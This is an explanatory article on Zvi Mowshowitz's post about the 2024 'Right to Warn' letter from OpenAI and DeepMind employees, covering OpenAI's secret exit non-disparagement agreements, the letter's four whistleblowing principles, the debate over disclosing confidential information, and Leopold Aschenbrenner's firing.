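# Zvi Mowshowitz on the 2024 "Right to Warn" Letter from AI Company Employees

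## The post and the OpenAI exit agreements behind it

*OpenAI #8: The Right to Warn* is a long post that Zvi Mowshowitz published in June 2024 on his newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase. Mowshowitz writes about the AI industry and takes seriously the possibility that advanced AI could kill everyone. He usually quotes the people involved, often at length, and argues with them passage by passage. The post is mainly about an open letter in which thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let staff warn outsiders about risks. It also covers OpenAI's firing of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the contracts that OpenAI had pressed on departing employees. Mowshowitz had written about those contracts in May, in *OpenAI: Exodus* and *OpenAI: Fallout*, and the series continued at least to *OpenAI #16*. Minor items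 in the post cover OpenAI's growing team of lobbyists, its statement on consumer privacy, and an executive's remark that its mission did not include superintelligence. Others cover Microsoft's test of an early Bing chatbot in India without safety-board approval, chief executive Sam Altman's disputed claim to have chaired the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Y Combinator's small stake in OpenAI.

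Until May 2024, almost nobody outside OpenAI knew that its former employees had promised never to criticise the company. The letter appeared on 4 June, less than two weeks after OpenAI backed down over these agreements.

### How the agreements worked

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity. In 2024 this took the form of profit participation units, which entitle the holder to a share of any future profits, and many employees earned more in units than in salary. Employees earn the units gradually. Units already earned are vested equity, which people in the industry regard as the employee's own property, much like wages already paid.

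Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who uncovered the agreements, explained how they worked in a thread that Mowshowitz reproduces. A clause in the papers new employees signed on joining required anyone who left to sign "a general release of claims" within 60 days or have their units "cancelled and reduced to zero". A general release is ordinarily a waiver in which the two sides agree not to sue each other over anything that has happened so far. Nobody Piper spoke to at OpenAI had thought much about the clause, and even a careful reader would have expected only a waiver.

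The document employees received when they left OpenAI was called a "general release", but it was a long contract that included a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company even if the criticism was true and based on public information. Piper reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024) that the promise lasted for life. By her reading, a former employee might break it by telling a friend that OpenAI's latest research paper was poor.

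The same contract contained a confidentiality agreement (NDA). An ordinary NDA bars people from revealing a company's non-public information, and most technology companies use one. OpenAI's also covered the exit contract itself, so former employees who signed it could not say that they had. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee was silent because of the contract or simply had no complaints.

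The joining papers allowed 60 days, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven, which left little time to find a lawyer and get advice on a contract with millions of dollars at stake. When one employee asked for another week to review the documents, a company representative answered that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another employee, who wanted two more weeks, was told that refusing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book".

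Most people signed. When one man declined and sought legal counsel, OpenAI changed its threat, telling him that if he did not sign he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". Shares in a private company have no open market, so their holders have to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company approves and organises. He could therefore keep his units but never sell them.

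That threat was nearly as strong as a threat to cancel the units outright. Mowshowitz argues that the units would probably never pay out on their own. OpenAI would spend its profits building artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that is generally smarter than people), and once it had AGI, its terms would excuse it from handing the profits over. If he is right, a unit is worth only what someone else will pay for it, and the buyer needs OpenAI's permission.

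OpenAI could also cancel the vested equity of any employee it dismissed, entirely at its own discretion, under clauses that Vox found in the incorporation documents of the holding company for its equity. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who signed the June letter, noted that under the paperwork for joining the company, anyone fired for "cause" could lose their equity, and that "cause" included a breach of confidentiality. An employee who leaked information could therefore lose both their job and their equity.

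Non-disparagement clauses are fairly common, but the way OpenAI imposed its clause was unusual. One commenter told Piper that every company he had worked for put one in the offer letter, where a candidate can read it and turn the job down. Companies also often pay severance to departing employees who agree to keep quiet, but that is money the employees didn't already have. OpenAI surprised people with its clause when they left, and they risked losing equity they already owned if they didn't sign. Piper looked for other major companies that did the same and found only TikTok. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

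The contracts were also legally doubtful because OpenAI offered people only what it already owed them. A contract normally requires consideration, meaning that each side gives the other something. Mowshowitz, who stresses that he is not a lawyer, thought a court might well refuse to enforce the agreements for this reason. But anyone who challenged them would have had to risk their own savings fighting a company worth some $80 billion, so even an unenforceable clause could keep people quiet for years.

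### Kokotajlo's refusal and Altman's denial

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it tried to build AGI. He and his wife thought hard about the exit contract and decided that his freedom to speak was worth more than the equity, which by Mowshowitz's account made up 85% of the family's net worth. Kokotajlo told OpenAI that he could not sign because he considered the policy unethical, and the company accepted this. He kept his right to criticise OpenAI but gained no new right to disclose what he had seen there, because he was still under an ordinary NDA.

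He seems to have been the first to refuse, as Piper's source close to the company knew of no earlier case. The arrangement had stayed secret because everyone who knew the terms had also promised not to mention them. Piper's first story came out on 17 May 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that this would be a change of policy. When she asked OpenAI whether it was, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

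Altman apologised publicly the next day. He repeated that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity, but admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling it. "I did not know this was happening and I should have," he wrote. He added that any former employee who was worried could contact him and the company would fix it.

On 22 May Vox published the documents. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people, had signed the letter telling departing employees to sign within 60 days or lose their units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the restrictive exit contract. Altman had signed the incorporation documents, which were dated 10 April 2023 and contained sweeping powers over equity, in three places on the signature page. Kwon had meanwhile told employees that the provision went back to 2019 and that his team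 had caught it about a month earlier. Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

Altman's signatures show that he personally approved the powers over equity thirteen months before he said that the provision in the exit papers had embarrassed him. They do not show what he had read or remembered. Mowshowitz grants that nobody in Altman's position can read everything he signs and that lawyers like to draft one-sided contracts. But he says he asked around before concluding that lawyers would not add something this rare and aggressive unless the client wanted it.

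The claim that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity may be true, but it proves little. If everybody signs, the company never has to carry out its threat. It could also shut a person out of every tender offer while leaving their vested equity formally untouched.

### What OpenAI gave up

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from existing clauses "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported.

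In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the employee, and people with bargaining power tend to get such terms. Piper put Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder and chief scientist who had left that month, in this group. She thought the leaders of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, probably belonged there too. The exception may therefore have applied to only a few people, including some who had seen the most at OpenAI.

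The wording of the release also varied from person to person, which became clear when former employees compared their emails. William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's safety research, quoted language in which the company "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". Jeremy Schlatter, an employee in 2017, had a message in which OpenAI "is releasing you from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision". (A non-solicitation provision stops a leaver from recruiting former colleagues.)

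"Is releasing you" gives up a right, while "does not intend to enforce" states only a present intention and leaves the contract in place, so current or future management could change its mind. Mowshowitz wrote that the second phrase would not give him as much comfort as he would like. A court might still hold OpenAI to it if someone had spoken out in reliance on the email, though few people would want to test that. The weaker phrase did apply to the whole agreement, including, Saunders assumed, the part that kept the agreement's existence secret, while Schlatter's firmer release covered only two provisions.

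In *OpenAI: Exodus*, Mowshowitz had argued that to put matters right, OpenAI should retroactively replace the exit contract with an ordinary release of claims. It should also return Kokotajlo's equity, unconditionally free everyone from non-disparagement, let people acknowledge their NDAs, and promise in writing that all of them could sell in every future tender offer. By the time of *OpenAI #8*, Kokotajlo had his equity back, according to his pro bono lawyer, Lawrence Lessig, and most former staff had some form of release. Mowshowitz kept returning to the remaining demands.

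His first complaint was that nobody had signed a new contract. OpenAI had sent emails, but it was unclear whether those emails bound the company. Beth Barnes, a former employee who runs METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had the same doubt about her own release because the original agreement required both parties to sign any change.

Tender offers worried Mowshowitz more. OpenAI had told Vox that former employees had always been eligible to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and "we don't expect that to change". He observed that this was not exactly a promise. Being eligible to sell at the same price also did not mean former employees could sell as much. CNBC found that in at least two tender offers, they could sell only $2 million of units, while current employees could sell $10 million. Mowshowitz also conceded that blocking some sales was not extraordinary,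 since the software firm Rippling had barred employees of its competitors from selling.

Under the documents CNBC saw, OpenAI could also buy back a former employee's interest at any time for its "Fair Market Value". Former employees said that whenever they received units, they had to file a form with the IRS giving the grant's fair market value as $0. Some had asked the company whether they could therefore lose all their equity for nothing. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled vested equity or required a repurchase at $0. Mowshowitz thought this was not very different from saying that it might.

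This last fear looks like the weakest of the three. The tax form gave the value of a grant on the day an employee received it, not the price of the units years later, and in February 2024 OpenAI had arranged a sale of employees' stakes at a valuation of $86 billion. If the company had then claimed the units were worthless, it would have had to justify that to a court, among others. Still, an employee with nearly all their savings in one company may keep quiet because of a risk they consider unlikely.

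The evidence suggests that OpenAI did not withhold releases from the former employees whose criticism it feared most. Some observers suspected that it had, because so few people had announced that they were free. Piper was "quite confident" that this was wrong. She had spoken to around half a dozen former employees before the release, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them from their agreements, with no pattern that would suggest hand-picking. Those who had signed before 2019 did not reliably get an email, but they got a release if they wrote to the personnel department and asked. Piper's sample was small and limited to people willing to talk to a reporter, but it is more direct evidence than the lack of announcements, which was the main basis for the suspicion.

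OpenAI also changed its rules on tender offers. In June 2024 it told employees that current and former staff could now take part equally, Fortune (2024) reported that December. According to Fortune, earlier offerings had penalised former employees who joined competitors, which is consistent with the assurance OpenAI had given Vox only if the penalty was something other than a lower price. Under the looser rules, even the heads of Anthropic could potentially sell any OpenAI shares they still held. The change eased Mowshowitz's main practical worry within months but did not remove it, because OpenAI could still rewrite the policy. Calcalist reported in 2026 that OpenAI was still running tender offers and had not yet gone public.

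### Why people stayed quiet anyway

When OpenAI released Schlatter from his duty not to criticise it, he wanted to say so publicly, but he noticed that he was still barred from revealing that the duty had ever existed. Even saying "I used to be bound by a non-disparagement agreement" would have broken the contract. He stayed silent until he had written to the personnel department for permission and received it. He acknowledged that he may have been unusually cautious. His position was also not typical, because he had worked at OpenAI when it was purely a non-profit and so had no equity to lose. But if other former employees read their release emails as closely as he did and didn't think to ask for permission, they would still have appeared to outsiders to be bound by the ban.

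Barnes, whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, had signed the secret release, but as far as she could recall, fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions. She had assumed that the clause could not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and she later learned from legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. She had sold her equity the year before to avoid a conflict of interest with her work at METR, and it had not occurred to her that OpenAI could take it back or stop her from selling. If signing influenced her at all, she thought, it was because she wanted a reputation for keeping agreements, so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information.

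Still, she said she and many other researchers had felt unable to share their criticisms honestly beyond a few trusted people. She put confidentiality agreements at the top of her list of reasons. She argued that the NDA already bars employees from disclosing anything they saw inside the company. A non-disparagement clause therefore adds something only when the criticism draws on public information, and outsiders can usually make that criticism too.

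Next she listed the companies' informal powers. A company can be a little less keen to collaborate with a critic, enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly against them, make life harder for their friends who still work there, or lie to other employees about their conduct. These powers don't come from contracts, so releasing people from their agreements can't remove them. Her remaining reason was that many researchers want to be neutral experts rather than campaigners, which is more a choice than a form of pressure.

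Barnes is only one person, and her position was unusual because she had already sold her equity and her organisation needs the cooperation of the companies it tests. Kokotajlo plainly had money at stake. But other people Piper interviewed fit Barnes's account better. When a commenter suggested that former employees might fear Altman more than losing their equity, Piper replied that this was "100% a thing" among many of those she had spoken to.

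The pressure Barnes described did not depend on the clause OpenAI withdrew. In October 2026, three researchers whom OpenAI had fired said the company was punishing them for speaking up about safety, Huo reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI replied that they had mishandled sensitive information.

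## What the letter's four principles ask for

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* begins by acknowledging that AI could do enormous good. It also lists risks, from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over AI systems that could end in human extinction. The signatories hope that scientists, policymakers and the public can help reduce these risks, but argue that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight.

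The signatories also don't trust the companies' own governance structures to solve the problem. Carroll Wainwright, who left OpenAI the week before he signed, explained why in a statement that Mowshowitz reprints. Over the previous six months, he had lost much of his faith that OpenAI's non-profit board could hold the for-profit business to its mission, as it was supposed to do. The board had fired Altman in November 2023, taken him back within days and then lost most of its members.

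The signatories next argued that AI companies had non-public information about what their systems could do, how well their protective measures worked and how serious the various risks were. In 2024 the companies had only weak obligations to share any of this with governments, and none to share it with the public. TIME gave the example of President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required companies to disclose their safety-testing plans to the Department of Commerce but not to publish them. The signatories concluded that, without effective government oversight, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements let them raise their concerns only with the companies themselves, and whistleblower laws mostly protected reports of illegal acts.

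Jacob Hilton wrote that AI companies reassure the public mainly through voluntary commitments, and that outsiders have no good way to check whether a company is keeping them. His example was OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's plan for testing its models for catastrophic risks. He thought it was thorough and well drafted, but said the teams carrying it out might not get enough time, in which case they could complain only to OpenAI.

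Something like this had happened that spring. OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 that it would test new models rigorously. But according to a newspaper report carried by the Sun Journal, some members of its safety team felt pressured to rush a new testing protocol so that GPT-4 Omni could launch in May 2024. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. The reporters learned of the pressure from three people who would speak only anonymously because they feared retaliation. Their accounts of feeling rushed don't prove that the tests were inadequate.

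AI companies were still making voluntary promises in 2026. On 29 September the heads of several of them, including OpenAI, signed a non-binding agreement at the White House, Xinhua reported. Four days later David Robinson, who had just left OpenAI, argued in an essay in *The Atlantic* that the company hurried from one launch to the next without taking enough care. Few people outside OpenAI could have judged that for themselves, but Robinson had helped to draft its risk framework and had overseen the safety reports for twelve model launches.

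### Who signed

Eleven of the thirteen signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names. Hilton, Wainwright, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, Ramana Kumar had left DeepMind, and Neel Nanda still worked at DeepMind. The other six stayed anonymous, including all four who then worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

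No current OpenAI employee signed the letter by name, and neither did two former ones. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that OpenAI was not doing well on open criticism. Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, told Kevin Roose of the New York Times, in a report reprinted by the NZ Herald, that the current employees had withheld their names because they feared retaliation. Ziegler, by contrast, told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday, that he had not been afraid to speak up internally when he worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2021. But he left before ChatGPT came out, and speaking up among colleagues is much safer than signing a public letter.

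Mowshowitz also cautioned that the signatories were a small percentage of OpenAI's current and former staff. The company had about 770 employees in November 2023, so four of them would be roughly half of one percent. Four is less trivial compared with the number of employees working on AGI safety, the work closest to the letter's subject. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had had about 30 people in that group and that about 16 remained by August. It is not publicly known how many of the anonymous signatories belonged to it. If employees feared retaliation, some who agreed with the letter would not have signed it, so the count is a poor guide to how widely OpenAI's staff shared its concerns.

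### Freedom to criticise and a way to report

The four principles differ mainly in what information staff could share and with whom. Saunders explains them most clearly in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He defines a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing or could cause harm. He defines confidential information as anything non-public about a company, including its internal discussions, and trade secrets as the confidential information that another organisation could use to copy the company's systems and take away its competitive advantage. He illustrates the principles with an invented company, AICorp, and an employee called Eve, and warns that the principles are not precise enough to serve as laws.

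Under the first principle, a company would not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risk-related concerns, and it would not punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". Staff could tell anyone their opinions and discuss anything already public, but they would gain no right to reveal confidential information. Saunders gives OpenAI's exit contract as an example of a breach. The word "hindering" is usefully broad. It seems to cover shutting a critic out of tender offers as well as cancelling their equity, but it does not cover firing them.

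Saunders quotes this principle without the words "for risk-related concerns", and in that form it would protect criticism of any kind. A company could honour the narrower published version and still forbid former employees to complain publicly about their pay.

The second principle would give current and former staff a "verifiably anonymous" way to take concerns to the company's board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The signatories don't define "verifiably", but presumably staff should be able to check that the company can't trace a report. Staff could pass on any confidential information relevant to the concern, including trade secrets. Saunders wants the independent organisation to have a duty to protect what it receives. Ideally it would also have enough standing to announce that it had received several concerns and thought the company was behaving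 irresponsibly on some issue, without giving the details.

In Mowshowitz's good version of anonymous reporting, an AICorp employee's report goes simultaneously to every board member, to a regulator if relevant, and to a technical expert at a government body with no regulatory power. In his bad version, AICorp's whistleblower phone line leads to a single board member, who can identify the caller and suppress anything embarrassing. Staff can also abuse the process, as when an AICorp employee fills in the whistleblower form with trade secrets unrelated to any risk, hoping that someone will leak them.

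Newsday reported that OpenAI responded to the letter by saying it already had an anonymous integrity hotline for employees to express concerns. The signatories wanted a channel that was also open to former employees and reached people outside the company.

### A culture of open criticism

Under the third principle, companies would "support a culture of open criticism" and let current and former staff raise risk-related concerns with anyone, including the public, as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. The signatories accepted that companies could keep their technology secret, but objected to non-disclosure agreements so broad that staff could hardly discuss risk at all. Roose overstated their position when he wrote, in the report carried by the NZ Herald, that they wanted an end to non-disclosure agreements.

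Saunders imagines a company whose managers say openly in meetings that they don't care whether their AI systems make fair decisions. Repeating this outside the company would reveal nothing about how the technology works, but an ordinary confidentiality agreement would forbid it. Saunders reads the third principle as allowing it.

Mowshowitz wrote that the first three principles "should be entirely uncontroversial, although good luck with the third". His summary of the third mentions only a culture of open criticism about safety. But if Saunders is right about what it covers, staff could publish a good deal of confidential information without first trying any internal process, which many companies would find very controversial. The wording also allows a milder reading that better fits Mowshowitz's verdict, in which staff may talk about risks in public but must still keep to their confidentiality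 agreements.

His doubt about whether companies would carry it out is easier to share. In Saunders's example, AICorp invites its staff to post once a month about how their safety work is going, "warts and all". In the good version they do so, and researchers elsewhere send useful comments. In a bad version AICorp quietly reprimands anyone who posts something negative, so only cheerful posts appear and outside readers can't tell that anyone has been silenced. Saunders would also count it as a breach if AICorp fired someone for a research paper that criticised the AI industry using only public information. But he considers it misuse on Eve's part when she uses the monthly post to attack her manager over something unrelated to her systems, and he doesn't extend the protection to that.

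Real firings are harder to judge than Saunders's examples. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. It fired three safety researchers later that year, citing a "breach of trust", according to *OpenAI Says Three Fired Safety Researchers Got The Boot* (Welborn, 2026). Twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect the company's whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI may be telling the truth in both cases, but a company that did punish critics would probably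 also give some other reason for firing them, and signing the third principle would not help outsiders tell the difference.

### Going public as a last resort

The fourth principle asks companies to promise not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about a risk, even trade secrets, "after other processes have failed". The signatories accept that people should not reveal more than they need to, and that once a company has an adequate anonymous process, staff should try it first.

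Saunders gives an example of how this might work. AICorp has an anonymous process for raising concerns, and its policy allows 30 days for a reply explaining how it will deal with them. Eve submits a report and gets no answer within 30 days. She then talks to a reporter, sharing as little confidential information as she can, and AICorp is not allowed to punish her. If she had ignored the process and immediately posted a rant on Twitter that included trade secrets, she would have broken the rules.

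The example is easy to judge because AICorp misses its own deadline. Suppose it had replied on day 29 with a plan Eve considered worthless. The letter contains no test for whether the process has then failed, and names nobody to decide. Saunders says companies should avoid retaliating against an employee who publicly claims the process has failed, which would leave the first judgement to Eve. Much of the argument over the fourth principle is about whether companies could accept that.

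Mowshowitz, who prints the whole letter, summarizes this principle as a promise not to retaliate when staff share confidential information about risks, "if employees first use a created confidential and anonymous process". That covers Eve's case but leaves out the letter's last sentence, which says that while no adequate process exists, staff "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public". "Retain" is an odd word, since the signatories had just complained that confidentiality agreements denied them this freedom. TIME's summary also left out the case where no adequate process exists.

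The omission matters because the omitted case was probably the one that applied in June 2024. The signatories define an adequate process as one that reaches the board, regulators and an independent organisation. OpenAI's hotline, as the company described it, did not clearly do that. If OpenAI had signed the letter that week, its staff could have gone to the press at once, and the company would have had a strong reason to build a proper process quickly. Elsewhere in his post, Mowshowitz does consider this possibility, asking what anyone can do if there is danger and "there is no process or the process has failed". He also recognises that the signatories wanted the threat of disclosure to push companies into creating a procedure that people would use. But his summary makes the fourth principle look more modest than it is, even though he thinks it asks too much.

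### The complaint that the letter reveals no danger

Some readers had expected the signatories to expose something. *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, from the technology newsletter Platformer, said that anyone looking for jaw-dropping allegations would probably be disappointed, and complained that such letters contain little about what safe development would look like in practice. Kristian Hammond, who directs CASMI, an AI safety centre at Northwestern University, was harsher in *The Open Letter*. He said he had expected an account of bias, misinformation and loss of control, and found it "baffling" that the signatories were worrying about a piece of paper instead. He urged them to speak out at once, since they could write books even if OpenAI took all their money.

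But writing a book would not release them from a confidentiality agreement. Platformer acknowledged that the agreements might explain why the charges seemed so thin.

In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Nanda said he had no current warning to give about DeepMind or about Anthropic, his former employer, and no particular criticism of how either treated whistleblowers. He signed because he thought any company trying to build AGI should have to earn the public's trust, and that a protected right to report problems was a key first step. He also wanted to make clear that the letter was not only about OpenAI. Ziegler similarly told the Associated Press that he was less interested in scolding OpenAI than in getting all the leading companies to accept more oversight.

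This is a good answer for Nanda, because staff need a reporting procedure before they have something to report. It works less well for Kokotajlo and Saunders, who had left OpenAI because they no longer trusted it. Readers could fairly ask them why. Kokotajlo did give Roose one specific example. He said he had been told that in 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India without approval from the safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI, and that some OpenAI staff believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. A Microsoft spokesman denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model, and Platformer cited the denial as a reason to find the allegations thin. Microsoft then reversed itself and confirmed Kokotajlo's account. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* (2026) quotes a New Yorker article in which Hilton recalls that the missed safety review was "completely ignored".

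Saunders gave more specifics three months after the letter, when he testified before a Senate subcommittee. In his *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he said that for long periods, security flaws would have let him or hundreds of other OpenAI engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He also said that OpenAI had repeatedly prioritized releasing products over rigorous testing for dangerous capabilities. He attached the letter as an appendix and asked the senators for a clear point of contact and legal protection for employees who come forward.

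## The dispute over disclosing confidential information

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not object to the spirit of the letter, but he thought the fourth principle was "obviously crazy" because it would protect people who reveal confidential information. In a reply to the signatories, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, he wrote that most professions that manage risk end up with some kind of whistleblower protection, and that public discussion of the dangers of AGI was critically important.

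### Achiam's objection and Askell's reply

Achiam argued that such disclosures can be "outright dangerous" even when the person means well. He gave no example, but the security flaws that Saunders later described to the Senate provide one. An employee who published the details before the flaws were fixed would have shown thieves how to steal GPT-4.

Achiam also thought the wording was far too loose, giving safety staff "carte blanche" to reveal whatever they saw fit. He is partly right. The letter limits what staff may reveal and when, but it lets them judge whether a process has failed, and at a company with no adequate process they don't have to try one before disclosing. The promise would also cover every current and former employee, not only the safety staff he mentioned.

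Achiam also wrote that people at AI companies who worried about AGI had always been free to say so in public, and that the companies' leaders had supported them. In return, they had followed one rule, not to share confidential information. He argued that if safety researchers now claimed a right to break that rule, product teams would stop trusting them and stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. He would have preferred a narrower request about discussing risk without disclosing confidential material.

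Mowshowitz doubted that there was only one rule. He wrote that current OpenAI employees did not talk in public as though they could express views close to his own. Achiam's narrower request would also have changed little for the signatories, since they were complaining about the confidentiality agreements.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic answered the point about meetings from her own experience. She said colleagues had asked about her ethical concerns before launches, knowing she might delay or stop a launch. They didn't want to go ahead if there was a serious problem, and they trusted her to be reasonable. She added that Anthropic had an anonymous hotline for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling the risks of more capable models.

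Askell answered half of Achiam's argument. He had not distinguished between colleagues who try to block a launch from inside the company and those who attack it in public afterwards. Askell showed that at one company, colleagues who objected internally could be welcome. She didn't say that her colleagues would have been as open with her if they had expected her to take what she heard to a reporter. Mowshowitz also distinguished between the two. He thought that anyone in the room who believes a launch is unsafe has a duty to try to stop it, but that breaking confidentiality is "a higher bar", and that almost everyone is far too quick to do it.

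### Why the signatories wanted a fallback

Saunders supported the fourth principle because companies have an incentive to design their reporting processes, and to define what is confidential, in ways that keep everything quiet. He thought staff needed another option in case companies did this, but that nobody should have to use it if the process was fair and responsive.

He gave the example of a whistleblower line that leads to a single board member. A company with only that line would have no adequate process under the letter, so it could not punish staff who went to the press. It could end that risk at any time by setting up a proper channel. Mowshowitz says Daniel Ziegler made a similar case, and that both men saw the letter's goal as a procedure people would actually use. Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI, at least, would probably not create one unless failing to do so had consequences.

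### Mowshowitz's alternative

Mowshowitz makes his own argument in pieces, in between the quotations. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. An employee whose concern depends on confidential information needs some way to get it to people with the authority to act, going around their managers if necessary.
2. OpenAI probably won't provide one unless it would suffer for failing to, so staff need a fallback, but the fallback must not give them carte blanche.
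3. The fourth principle doesn't give them carte blanche, and its effects would not be as bad as Achiam says.
4. It still goes too far, because no promise not to retaliate is credible and the threat of disclosure would do a lot of damage.
5. People should therefore push companies to carry out the first three principles "for real", and find other ways to press them to build strong reporting procedures.
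6. There should also be a regulator that can receive the information in confidence and step in if the company's procedure fails.
7. If all of that fails and the danger is bad enough, the employee should break the rule and take the consequences, which other people may choose to soften afterwards.

He calls the last step "A duty to warn, rather than a right to warn", and says that ideally we would do better.

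Mowshowitz also distinguished between firing someone, taking their equity, and suing them for damages. He thought it "highly reasonable" to ask, as a minimum, that companies not sue or blacklist people for sounding the alarm, but he didn't say what should happen to their equity. Jacob Hilton, in a statement Mowshowitz reprinted, said OpenAI had recently withdrawn the clause that put equity at risk after a breach of confidentiality, but that staff could still fear being fired and sued.

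This concession is larger than it looks, because six of the seven people who signed the letter by name had already left the company they were warning about and could not be fired. For them, protection from lawsuits and blacklisting would be most of what the fourth principle offers. Mowshowitz disagrees with the letter mainly about whether a company may fire a current employee who publishes its secrets. Most people would probably say it may, at least when the employee turns out to be wrong. Mowshowitz says that any sane version of the principle would include a warning to staff that "you had better be right".

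### Which promises are worth having

If no promise against retaliation is credible, it isn't clear why Mowshowitz should want companies to sign the other three principles, which also contain promises.

This objection applies least to the first principle. A company that deletes a non-disparagement clause no longer has the clause it would need in court, and a former employee can check the contract. Outsiders can partly check the second, because they can see whether an independent organisation receives reports, but staff still have to believe that nobody will trace their reports. The third has nearly the same weakness as the fourth, because a manager who resents public criticism or a leak can find another reason to fire the employee. Mowshowitz seems to have sensed this when he wished companies "good luck" with the third, but he didn't apply his argument about credibility to it.

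The same test supports his distinction between punishments. A lawsuit is public, and the employee could show a judge a written promise not to sue. Blacklisting leaves much less evidence, so a promise not to blacklist protects the employee less, even though Mowshowitz groups the two together.

His two reasons for rejecting the fourth principle are also in tension. If staff don't believe the promise, it won't embolden many of them to disclose anything, so the threat of disclosure should hardly grow. He could answer that managers would react to the policy anyway, by keeping safety staff away from sensitive work or not hiring them. That is possible, and is essentially Achiam's argument about meetings. But then the damage depends on how nervous managers are, and Askell's experience suggests that this varies between companies.

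### Aschenbrenner's memo

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported for The Information that the company had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, but that it was unclear what they had leaked. In June Aschenbrenner gave his side to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* quotes Aschenbrenner's account. He says he wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its key algorithms or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly told him it was helpful, though Mowshowitz's summary says OpenAI did not respond. A few weeks later, after a major security incident, he sent the memo to a couple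 of board members. He says the board then pressed the company's leaders about security, the leaders were unhappy with him, and HR gave him an official warning. Mowshowitz adds that, according to Aschenbrenner, HR called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive.

The alleged leak was a different document. Aschenbrenner said he had written some ideas about safety and security measures and sent them to three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive, and that this was normal at OpenAI. The company objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028, a timeline he considered already public. Before firing him, it had a lawyer ask whether he and his team were loyal to the company and what he had been doing while the board was removing Altman. He was one of the few employees who had not signed the letter calling for Altman's return. He said OpenAI told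 him he got "a firing and not a warning" because of the security memo.

Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner just before he would have earned close to a million dollars in equity, then offered him the equity if he signed the exit papers, which he refused to do. Mowshowitz presumed from the timing that OpenAI might have wanted the leverage, but the timing alone is not enough to establish that.

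More than a week after the interview, Mowshowitz had seen no denial from OpenAI, although the company had already issued a general one. Tech Newsday's *Former OpenAI employee alleges plan for AGI bidding war* (2024) reported on 10 June that OpenAI said it did not penalise employees for speaking out. NDTV later reported that a spokesperson had told Business Insider that the issues Leopold Aschenbrenner raised internally and with the board were not the reason for his dismissal. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, also later told the New York Times that the company appreciated his concerns and that "this did not lead to his separation". The Star in Malaysia republished the Times report as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

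That report linked his memo to a breach in early 2023, when a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from employees' discussions of its technology. Bourgeois disputed his description of the incident and said OpenAI had dealt with it and told the board before he joined the company, according to CryptoSlate. If he meant that breach, his chronology has a problem, because he said the incident happened a few weeks after he wrote the memo. He may have meant another one. The date of the breach doesn't settle why OpenAI fired him, and the two sides contradict each other about the reason.

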